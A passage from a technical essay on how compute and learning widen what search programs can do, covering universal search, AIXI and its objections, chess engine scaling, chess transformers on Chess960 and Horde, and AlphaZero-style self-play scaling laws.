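over all programs p that produce the solution and check it in T steps. The two examples have Kt complexities of about 30 and 110. With a budget of 2^k steps, universal search finds solutions with complexity up to about k. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore adds ten bits. Problems that were out of reach become solvable and nobody has touched the program, so compute alone has widened the range of what it can do. But the range widens very slowly, since going from 30 bits to 110 takes eight such increases in a row.

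In principle, universal search can reach an enormous range of problems, but with a feasible amount of compute it can find only solutions that are both short and quick to run.

Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and still manage to prove theorems, so they probably contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He leaves open whether some search algorithm is so good that no other could beat it tenfold, even on a special infinite set of cases. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) studied whether the slowdown could grow polynomially with program length instead of exponentially. If it could, universal search would quickly solve every puzzle whose answers are short and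 easy to check, because a program that simply prints the answer is barely longer than the answer. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this.

Another variant, from Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), replaces the multiplicative constant with a small one but adds a large fixed number of steps. Instead of checking each answer, it relies on proofs about programs. The algorithm spends a tenth of its time listing proofs, looking for ones which show that some program computes the required function within a stated time. It spends another tenth working out those time limits for the given input, and the rest running whichever program has the best limit so far. Apart from the time needed to work out the limits, it is at most five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof, plus the fixed number of steps. That number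 doubles with every bit of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits already brings it above 10^300. Hutter adds that the theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

### AIXI

Universal search solves one problem at a time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extends the idea to AIXI, an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it doesn't know. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to maximise the total reward up to some horizon.

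If the agent knew how its environment worked, it could in principle compare all its possible policies and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers every program q that could be generating its environment and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. It scores a policy p by

V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q),

where R(p, q) is the future reward that p would collect if q were the true environment, and the sum covers all programs that agree with everything observed so far. AIXI takes the action that the best policy recommends, drops the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the calculation.

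The definition takes a few lines and mentions no particular task. It covers every computable environment, and Hutter shows how to express board games, prediction and learning from labelled examples in the same form. The reward still comes from outside the agent. Hutter says that people will eventually be the agent's environment and "want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

An agent can cover every environment and still do badly in some of them. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. Two environments differ only in which action leads where. An agent that doesn't know which one it is in will do perfectly in one and get nothing in the other. No amount of compute helps, because the agent has no information before its first action that distinguishes the two. In another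 example, only one action out of a large number N ever earns a reward. Any method that doesn't know which action it is will, in the worst case, make at least N − 1 mistakes before finding it. The robot with the coconut has the same difficulty if it gets no signal that it is getting closer.

### Objections to AIXI, and the replies

The obvious objection to AIXI is that nobody can run it. The sum includes infinitely many programs, some of which never produce their next output, and no general method can identify them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves the stronger result that no program can produce a series of guesses sure to settle on the right actions for AIXI in its standard form. As a partial reply, the paper offers a version that comes as close as one likes to the best expected reward and for which such a program exists, though nobody watching the guesses could tell when they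 had settled. Hutter defends AIXI on the grounds that it reduces the problem of intelligence to questions about computation, and that a formal theory can be valuable even if nobody can run it.

He also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle, which limits programs to l bits in length and t steps per cycle. It first searches every proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Then, in each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. The proofs serve as the verifier, since without them a program could be selected by outputting an absurdly high estimate.

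Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps. With 1,000 steps and 100 bits, that is again 10^33, this time for every action, and the initial search through proofs typically takes far more. Hutter acknowledges that the guarantee also has a gap, because a program that acts well is never used if there is no short proof that its estimates are valid.

A subtler objection is that AIXI's behavior depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure the length of programs. Switching languages changes every length by at most the size of an interpreter. For universal search, a 100-bit interpreter could multiply the running time by 10^30, but the verifier would still reject wrong answers. A program that only predicts a sequence recovers from a poor choice of language after a limited number of extra mistakes. AIXI may never recover, because its predictions determine which actions it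 takes, and it learns only from the results of those actions.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any computable policy, there is a language that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as its expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. The shortest programs in such a language might describe worlds that punish any departure from the policy forever. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never learns that the punishment wouldn't happen. The paper concludes that this "undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a language that prevents AIXItl from acting at all.

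The usual reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding Thompson sampling alleviates the problem, because its random guesses sometimes make the agent test beliefs it would otherwise never question. But exploring can also lead the agent into a bad state it can't escape, so this doesn't restore a guarantee of doing well in every environment.

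### What remains fixed

These objections matter a great deal for AIXI as a definition of intelligence, but less for the question of frames. Universal search already shows that a fixed program need not have a narrow range. Its vocabulary is strings of bits and its moves are whatever a computer can do, so neither restricts it to particular tasks. The third part of the frame, the goal, is unspecified until somebody supplies a verifier. AIXI's goal is also left open, and the reward specifies it.

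Jaeger's argument therefore still holds in a narrower form. He can accept the results about universal search and reply that it only solves problems somebody has already made well defined. A program could try to generate its own problems by listing verifiers the way it lists programs. But almost all of these endless problems would be worthless, and the program would need a further standard for choosing between them, which universal search doesn't provide. Universal search also doesn't show that any particular program will become more capable with a practical amount of compute.

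### Learning as a way to cut the search

The factor 2^l comes from treating all programs of the same length alike. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity, pointed out that experience should change this. If pieces of code recur in solutions, the searcher can give them short names, so new programs that use them are shorter and get more time.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop this idea for language models. Write m(p) for the share of time that a program p receives. The search then takes about T/m(p) steps, so anything that raises the share of the right program speeds up the search in proportion. If learning shortens the description of the 100-bit program to 20 bits, the cost falls from 10^33 steps to 10^9. In general,

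log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D),

where h is a record of the steps that lead to the solution, ℓ(h) is its length in the searcher's code before learning, and ℓ(h | D) is its length after learning from data D. Even a hint worth ten bits makes the search about a thousand times faster.

On this view, training compute can replace a vast amount of run-time compute, but how much depends on the data. If past and future tasks come independently from one source, the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the source's Kolmogorov complexity. If that source takes 50 bits to describe, the speed-up is at most a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, however many examples there are. Achille and Soatto expect larger speed-ups from human text because the amount of information a stretch of text shares with what follows has been found to keep growing with its length. Their formula for how the speed-up grows assumes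 that this pattern continues.

They also conclude that a system with a verifier and unlimited time doesn't need to learn, since brute force will eventually find a solution. Rising scores could therefore come from more searching rather than more insight, so they want to measure success per unit of compute.

Learning weakens the guarantee of universal search, because giving more time to familiar kinds of program leaves less for the rest, and a program whose share falls to zero never runs. A searcher can avoid this by spending half its time on programs it has learned to favour and half on plain universal search. It is then never more than about twice as slow as plain universal search alone. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) presents a method of this general kind, which solves one problem after another and searches among programs that reuse earlier solutions.

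A language model lacks this protection. Suppose it usually solves a problem quickly but has a 1 per cent chance of starting a line of reasoning that never ends. If it must finish each attempt before starting the next, its average solving time is infinite. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model is not an optimal solver until it runs inside a procedure that divides time among several attempts, as universal search does. Their theorems also assume a verifier. If a system has to learn from examples what counts as success, a faster search may just find a wrong answer that passes the learned check sooner.

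## Chess: more search, and what happens when the rules change

The rules of chess have barely changed since the first chess programs, so chess shows what extra compute does when the rules stay the same. The compute used by chess programs grew by a factor of about 10^8 between 1957 and 2019, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). A chess engine also has an easier job than universal search, because the rules define the possible moves and the engine only has to try those, not whole programs.

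### Alpha-beta search

Most engines build on a method called minimax. The program looks ahead a certain number of plies (moves by one side) and scores each position it reaches. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will always choose its best move. If every position has b legal moves and the program looks d plies ahead, it must score about b^d positions. The Chessprogramming wiki puts the average number of legal moves per position at 35 to 38.

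Alpha-beta search reaches the same decision with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it no worse than level, whatever the opponent does. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it checks wins a knight for nothing. It can drop B without looking at the other replies, because the opponent already has an answer that makes B worse than A.

The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it always tries the best move first, it has to consider all the moves at every other ply but only one reply at the plies in between. With b = 35, the count grows as 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 and so on, or about b^(d/2).

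| Plies ahead | No pruning (35^d) | Best case (about 35^(d/2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 43,000 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 53 million |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine 200 million positions per second. At that speed, searching ten plies would take 160 days without pruning and less than a second with the best possible pruning. Even then, the work grows exponentially, because each further ply multiplies it by about six, instead of 35 without pruning. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly four plies instead of two.

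Modern engines also estimate which moves are unpromising and search them less deeply. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the project behind the engine Stockfish, reports how many positions each version examined in a single search from the starting position. To reach a nominal depth of 30 plies, Stockfish 9 needed 208 million positions and Stockfish 17 needed only 6.3 million, equivalent to searching about 1.9 and 1.7 moves per ply. Even a perfect alpha-beta search with 35 moves per position would need about 10^23 positions to reach that depth, so Stockfish must cut almost every line short.

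Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this kind of guessing can discard the right move. One of rebel13.nl's *Experiments* matched Stockfish 8 against ProDeo, an old-fashioned engine, at the same nominal search depth. ProDeo scored at least 90 per cent at depths of three to five plies, but Stockfish was ahead from depth ten onwards. Stockfish reaches any given depth with so little computation that in a normal game it can search much deeper than its opponent, which more than makes up for what it misses.

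### What a doubling of compute is worth

While planning its hardware, Deep Blue's designers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, or about 60 per doubling. Thompson and colleagues compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a slightly larger gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. A 73-point advantage is enough to score about 60% over 100 games. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) recounts experiments by a different Thompson, the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who used a chess machine called Belle and found that searching one ply deeper was worth about 200 points. If each extra ply takes six times as much compute, that is a little under 80 points per doubling.

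Compute accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in strength in the 1957–2019 data, but programs with more compute were usually also newer and better written, so this comparison cannot cleanly separate faster machines from better software. Software must have contributed a great deal. The same paper cites a finding that a modern engine would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more hardware.

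A cleaner test is to match an engine against a copy of itself that has twice as long to think. rebel13.nl did this with Stockfish 9:

| Time for 40 moves, before doubling | Gain from doubling (Elo) | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 109 | 55% |
| 1 minute | 83 | 61% |
| 5 minutes | 46 | 65% |
| 20 minutes | 45 | 67% |

The gain shrinks as games get longer. The last match had only 100 games, so its result could easily be off by 40 points, but other engines show the same pattern. The Chessprogramming wiki lists gains of 144, 133 and 112 points for the first three doublings with the engine Komodo 9.3.

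In more recent matches, the Stockfish developers gave version 14 more time than version 17. When both had ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, version 17 was 165 points stronger. With eight times as long, version 14 was 18 points stronger, so three doublings of its time gained it 183 points, an average of 61 each. Starting from a minute per game, three doublings reduced its deficit from 164 points to 46, an average gain of only 39 each.

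Part of this decline comes from the way Elo treats draws. Strong engines draw so often that the better one wins few games. The developers therefore reduced draws by starting these games from openings that favour one side. When they used more balanced openings, the same doublings were worth only 41 and 21 points. Adam Hair matched an engine called Gaviota against a copy of itself that was allowed twice as many positions per move. In a forum discussion, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, he reports that the decline is much smaller if draws are left out of the calculation.

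We would expect the remaining decline if engines are getting closer to perfect play. Chess is finite, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play it, although nobody knows how close engines are to that limit. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Stockfish's own measurements show a larger gain, at least for games lasting a minute or so.

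As gains from compute shrink, it takes more compute to make up for older software. Version 14 needed about six times more time to match version 17 in the ten-second games, and about 16 times more in the one-minute games.

### An engine that learns part of its job

Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, released in 2020, so it is not the typical rule-bound program it might seem to be. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network learned from the scores of an earlier version of Stockfish, whose evaluation relied on human rules of thumb. People still write the code that generates legal moves and decides which lines to search, and the network scores the positions at the end of those lines.

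The network has to be fast, because the engine uses it millions of times per search. Since a move affects only a few squares, the engine updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. When developers switched this shortcut off, the engine examined 46 per cent fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points.

In a tournament among versions 7 to 15 that started from unbalanced openings, version 12 gained 174 points over version 11, while no other version gained more than 96 over the one before it. The newer versions also gained less from endgame tables, which list the exact result of every position with few pieces. Tables covering up to six pieces added about 16 points for version 11, seven for version 12 and less than three for version 15.

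Stockfish both follows rules and learns, so we can't sort chess programs into those that do one and those that do the other. Adding a learned network made it much stronger at chess but didn't give it any new tasks. The network was trained only on chess, and the program still uses it only to evaluate chess positions. Learning can widen a system's abilities only if its training or use requires a wider range of them.

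### A position where looking further doesn't help

A fortress is a position in which one side has extra material but cannot make progress. In a simple example, White has a king, a bishop that moves on light squares and a pawn on the far right-hand file. Black has only a king, on the corner square where the pawn would promote. That square is dark, so the bishop can never attack it. If White takes away every square the king could move to, Black has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. An engine can look this position up in an endgame table because only four pieces are on the board.

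Larger fortresses are much harder for engines. A LessWrong post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, describes one in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, that cannot achieve anything. Black can leave the rooks alone and keep moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White.

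The engine's score changes only when its search reaches positions where the fifty-move rule applies. Under this rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Until then, nearly every line the engine examines ends with White still having the extra rooks, so the network gives White a high score. Searching 40 plies ahead therefore produces much the same score as searching 20.

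Fifty moves by each side is 100 plies. If Stockfish 17 kept examining about 1.7 times as many positions for each extra ply, doubling its compute would add 1.3 plies, and it would need more than 50 doublings to get from 30 plies to 100. This overstates the difficulty, because the same positions recur in a fortress and the engine can reuse its earlier work on them. But White can also delay the draw by restarting the count with a pawn move, if one is available.

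People also judge these positions without looking 100 plies ahead. They notice that White has no way through and that Black always has a safe move, and conclude that this will stay true however long the game lasts. This concept replaces a long calculation, as the concept of a glider does in the Game of Life. A network could in principle learn such a concept, but the post reports that Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose network learned from self-play, does no better on these positions. Roger Penrose used similar positions to argue that computers don't understand chess, and researchers later tried them on AlphaZero.

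One commenter on the post says that several methods for detecting fortresses exist, and plausibly explains why Stockfish's developers have shown little interest in them. Every change to the program has to pass a test of many games between the old and new versions. Fortresses are rare, so code that detects them adds little strength, and historically that hasn't justified the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that handles fortresses but plays slightly worse overall. For example, an engine could flag a possible fortress when White's score stays high but never rises as the search deepens, since a winning side should eventually get closer to checkmate.

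The fortress is a draw under the existing rules of chess, so minimax would judge it correctly with enough compute. But Stockfish is developed to score higher in ordinary games, and a program can keep improving by that standard while still misjudging positions that a beginner understands.

### New starting positions and a missing king

Extra search cannot give a chess engine the ability to handle new rules. In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. Stockfish can still play it because the pieces move the same way, the goal is still checkmate, and its search can start from any position.

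In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, however much compute it has, because its goal is to checkmate a king and White doesn't have one. People had to write a separate program, Fairy-Stockfish, which includes the rules of Horde and other variants. The same search methods work well once the program has the new goal.

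A neural network that only learned from examples might cope better, since nobody wrote the goal into it. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (October 2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. It took a line of text describing the position and gave a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. It did no searching, and the researchers didn't prevent it from choosing illegal moves.

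The training data came from ten million games on the website Lichess and contained about 525 million positions, each paired with the move that Stockfish 16 rated best. Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or those where one player has two bishops on the same colour of square. This let them test the network on positions that were definitely out-of-distribution.

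They used six unfamiliar sets of positions. Three contained positions like the ones they had removed, and two contained shuffled starting positions. The most extreme set gave White two to four rooks and three to 15 knights against a lone black king.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same as Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
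| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

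The network kept following the rules much more reliably than it kept matching Stockfish's moves, probably because most rules of movement are local. A knight moves the same way whether there are two knights on the board or 15, but the best move depends on all the pieces together. The network's four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles fit this explanation. All of them involved a pinned piece, which may not move because doing so would expose its own king to attack, so the network had to consider more than the piece it was moving. It made legal moves in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece.

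But agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of good play. A starting position offers several reasonable moves, so a player can differ from Stockfish without making a mistake. A player with ten knights against a lone king can also probably win in many ways. The puzzles are a better test because they usually have only one good move. On them, the network did almost as well in unfamiliar positions as in ordinary ones. It also found the whole solution in 54.7 per cent of unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 58.8 per cent of ordinary ones.

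The result for knights and rooks is still very poor, as the network did no better than a player choosing legal moves at random. White might have about 70 legal moves in such a position, so a random choice would match Stockfish's first choice between 1 and 2 per cent of the time and one of its top ten about 14 per cent of the time.

Its choices in Chess960 suggest that it relied on habit. In about 960 shuffled starting positions, it moved the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares forward 695 times. Stockfish chose those two moves only 267 times and spread the rest over many others, depending on where the pieces stood.

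### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess it scored 61 per cent and came third of six. In Chess960 it scored 36 per cent and came fifth. In Horde, against Fairy-Stockfish at the same levels, it scored 15 per cent and came last.

On Lichess, where it played against both people and programs, the drop came only in Horde:

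| Game | Lichess rating | Players it was better than |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 1178 | 8.4% |

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised patterns, so Chess960 handicaps them too, while Stockfish searches just as well from any starting position. But the mix of opponents also differed, with people playing 14 per cent of the standard games and 57 per cent of the Chess960 games, and the researchers couldn't control who chose to play. The tournament is better evidence that the shuffled start weakened the network, because the opponents were the same in both games.

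The network won 31 of its 250 tournament games of Horde as White and 45 of 250 as Black. The text of the paper gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours. Mészáros and colleagues were surprised that the network did better as Black, with a new goal, than as White, with the usual goal of checkmate. However, Black seems to have had the easier task, since it won 61 per cent of the games that the versions of Fairy-Stockfish played against each other.

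It's also doubtful that the network adapted to the new goal. Its input includes the position but not which game it is playing or how to win. As Black it captured pawns, which is usually a good idea in ordinary chess and is also how Black wins at Horde. What it had learned from chess carried over only well enough to beat weak opponents occasionally.

In Horde, 96 per cent of the network's moves were legal, but if errors occurred independently, about four in five games in which it made 40 moves would still contain at least one illegal move. At its rate of 99.92 per cent in standard chess, about one in 30 such games would.

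The network and Stockfish fail in different ways. Stockfish handles a shuffled start well but cannot play Horde until somebody rewrites it. The network produces moves in every case, but its play gets worse as the game moves further from its training data. It could play a somewhat wider range of games than ordinary Stockfish, but a program with the right rules and a search easily beat it.

### Would a larger network close the gap?

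Mészáros and colleagues trained only one size of network, so their experiment cannot show whether more compute would help the network adapt. They had borrowed their data and design from Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks of three sizes in 2024. Those networks estimated how good each legal move was, and the program played the move with the highest estimate.

| Parameters | Tournament Elo, standard chess | Puzzles solved |
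|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |

Here extra training compute made the networks stronger without any search during the game. The largest reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, with some help from Stockfish. When the network's five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them, because the network might otherwise have switched between winning plans without finishing the game. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move was still ahead in the tournament, where it scored 2711. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close that gap.

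They tested only the smallest network on Chess960. Its Lichess rating was 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960, a fall of 515 points. The later network was 30 times larger and had about the same Lichess rating in both games, but this doesn't show that size made the difference. The two networks learned to predict different things, played at different speeds and faced different opponents, and the smaller one could choose only from a list of legal moves.

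The networks also differ in how often they choose legal moves without that list. When Ruoss and colleagues let their move-rating network choose from all possible moves, it picked a legal one in at most 10.5 per cent of positions, and in none of those taken from standard openings. Its training included no illegal moves, so it never learned to give them low ratings. A network trained on the same games to name the best move chose a legal one at least 99.5 per cent of the time. So a network can learn to play strong chess without learning which moves are legal, if its training never requires it to.

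A proper test would train networks of several sizes on the same data and measure each one's strength in standard chess and Chess960 against the same opponents. If larger networks lost less strength when the starting position changed, more compute would be improving adaptation as well as skill. A test on Horde would need a further change, because a larger network would still have no information that the goal was different. The researchers would have to include the rules or the goal in the input, as people do when they describe an unfamiliar game to a language model, and train the network on enough different games for that information to affect its play.

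## AlphaZero and KataGo: what more self-play buys

The chess networks in the last section learned from Stockfish's evaluations. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from games against itself, with "no domain knowledge except the game rules", as *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) quotes from the original paper. It played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training.

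### The self-play loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe the network as a function that takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v. The value is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats these steps:

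1. From the current position, the program simulates many lines of play. Each simulation ends at a position that is new to the search tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses that value to update the average for every move on the line that led there.
3. After a set number of simulations, the program plays a move, favouring the ones that the search visited most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z.
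5. The program adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z, and p moves closer to π, the share of visits that the search gave each move.

Within a simulation, the search always follows the move with the highest value of

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so it scores about 0.16. Move B has an average of only 0.05 and a probability of 0.1, but with just four visits it scores 0.25, and the search tries it next. If B's average doesn't improve, its score drops below A's after five more visits.

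The training step reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the moves. The first term is large when the network forecasts the wrong result. The second is large when it gives a low probability to moves that the search favoured.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, and the network learns to imitate them. The next search then starts from better guesses. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, adds that self-play naturally orders its examples from easy to hard. The rules act as the verifier because they determine the game results on which every correction ultimately depends.

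Search still matters after training. Zahavy and colleagues report that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it plays its network's top-rated move without searching. The gap was larger for the small chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating was 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, a gain of about 96 points each time the number of searches doubled. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), this kind of program also gained more from extra thinking time than conventional engines did.

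### Whether the algorithm is specific to games

The AlphaZero algorithm learned three games, but each trained network plays only one. The network trained on chess has no input for a Go board and no output for placing a stone. More chess training would improve its chess, but to get a Go player the developers had to train a new network from random parameters. The ability to retrain for a different game also makes the algorithm more flexible than Stockfish. Zahavy and colleagues mention that chess players have used AlphaZero to try new variants of chess, which requires new rules and new training but no new ideas about good play.

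MuZero, a successor that DeepMind published in 2020, plans without the game's rules. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position after each move it considers, whereas MuZero learns a model from experience and uses it to predict the rewards, values and move probabilities that would follow. It learned the same three board games as AlphaZero and a collection of Atari video games. But people still supply its set of actions and its goal, in the form of a reward, and both stay fixed. A separate program that contains the rules still runs the game and reports what happened.

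People disagree about whether algorithms like AlphaZero are domain-specific. Some say that AlphaZero had plenty of help, since its developers gave it the rules, told it how to search and adjusted the set-up until training worked. Choosing tree search is itself a judgement about what kind of problem a board game is. On this view, training at a larger scale eventually makes up for missing human knowledge, but adding that knowledge would have produced the same strength sooner and with less compute.

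Others reply that rules are constraints, whereas an insight is an idea about how to win within them, such as controlling the centre of the board. Nobody gave AlphaZero any such ideas, and it outplayed programs that had them. They also point out that the method has been used beyond board games. Zahavy and colleagues cite extensions that found better ways to compress video and multiply matrices.

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, gives some support to the first group. It trains much as AlphaZero does, but Wu added hand-written inputs, including one that marks stones vulnerable to a common capturing sequence called a ladder. It also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board. Eric Jang, an engineer who rebuilt AlphaGo, estimates in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang* that KataGo reduced training compute by a factor of 40. However, some of Wu's improvements would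 also help in other games, so Go knowledge accounts for only part of the reduction.

The two groups largely agree about what AlphaZero was given but disagree about what to call it. People supplied the vocabulary, the moves and the goal, and AlphaZero learned everything else. The same was true of the work on matrix multiplication, because researchers first had to turn the search for a faster method into a game with moves and a score.

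### Elo and compute in small games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how additional training compute affects play in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, which can be any size, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and had each version play the others 1,024 times. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards this small, so he could also measure how far each network was from perfect play.

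On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute started at the level of random play, rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Jones summarises the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games, which corresponds to a lead of 120 points. The slope he measured is slightly steeper, at about 150 points per doubling, which corresponds to winning 70 per cent of games.

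Jones offers a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 100 and the other 200, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two-thirds of the time. Real players might behave similarly if more compute gave them a larger pool of strategies to choose from, though Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

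Before the experiment, Jones wondered whether the curves would show jumps, which might indicate that a network had suddenly grasped something important. The curves were smooth, but the networks could still have learned particular ideas suddenly. Elo averages over whole games, and many small jumps at different times would also produce a smooth curve. Jones adds that other games might behave differently.

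Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If this continued, a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, would need about 280 million times as much compute as a 9×9 board.

Jones also found that training can replace search. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute let a player search about 15 times less at the same strength, until no more search could be removed. This surprised him, because he had thought search needed much less compute than training. On reflection, he attributes the result to search having to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program is trained once and searches on every move, so more training is the better use of compute for a program that will play many games.

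Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. They write the expected score of player i against player j as

E = 1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α),

where Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the players' training compute, assuming that each has a network of the best size for its budget. They found an exponent α of 0.55 in both games, compared with about 1.3 for Jones's results. Twice the compute therefore gives an expected score of only 59 per cent, and ten times the compute is worth about 220 Elo points. They don't know why Hex is different, but suggest that it may be the type of game or the way that each study enlarged its networks.

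Playing strength followed a similar law as network size increased, with an exponent of about 0.88, so a fully trained network scores about 65 per cent against a network half its size. Again, the gains continued until play was almost perfect.

### Larger networks that play worse

The trend does not hold in every game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on checkers and Oware, an African game in which players move seeds around two rows of pits and capture them. Ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other Oware networks, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings, so the first Oware networks had not reached perfect play.

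Neumann and Gros attribute the fall to which positions come up most often. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and the number of possible positions keeps growing, so the positions a network sees most often are near the start. In checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board, so many different games end in the same few, nearly empty positions. The largest Oware networks evaluated these endings better than the smaller networks did but were worse at openings. During training, they first got better at openings and then lost some of that ability.

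Retaining endings at the expense of openings was a bad trade, because an ending offers so few moves that the search can usually find the right one with little help from the network. An opening is too complicated to search, so playing it well depends heavily on what the network knows. Neumann and Gros suspect that the endings survived because their correct values hardly change during training, while the value of an opening keeps changing as the players improve. They haven't proved this, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. Leaving late positions out of training does not solve the problem.

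They also found that in Connect Four, where larger networks did play better, the networks' errors were smallest on the most common positions and grew as positions became rarer. This was surprising because the rarer positions were easier for an ordinary alpha-beta solver. The networks' accuracy seemed to depend more on how often a position had come up than on how hard it was.

### Training from Penrose positions

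Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on chess positions that self-play would rarely reach. Their "Penrose set" had 53 puzzles that chess players had composed or collected to confuse computers, including fortresses and the positions associated with Roger Penrose. A second set contained difficult multi-move puzzles. The version of AlphaZero they tested had trained for less than a day, was weaker than the full one, and ran a million simulations per position.

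| Training | Penrose set | Multi-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.64% | 11.76% |
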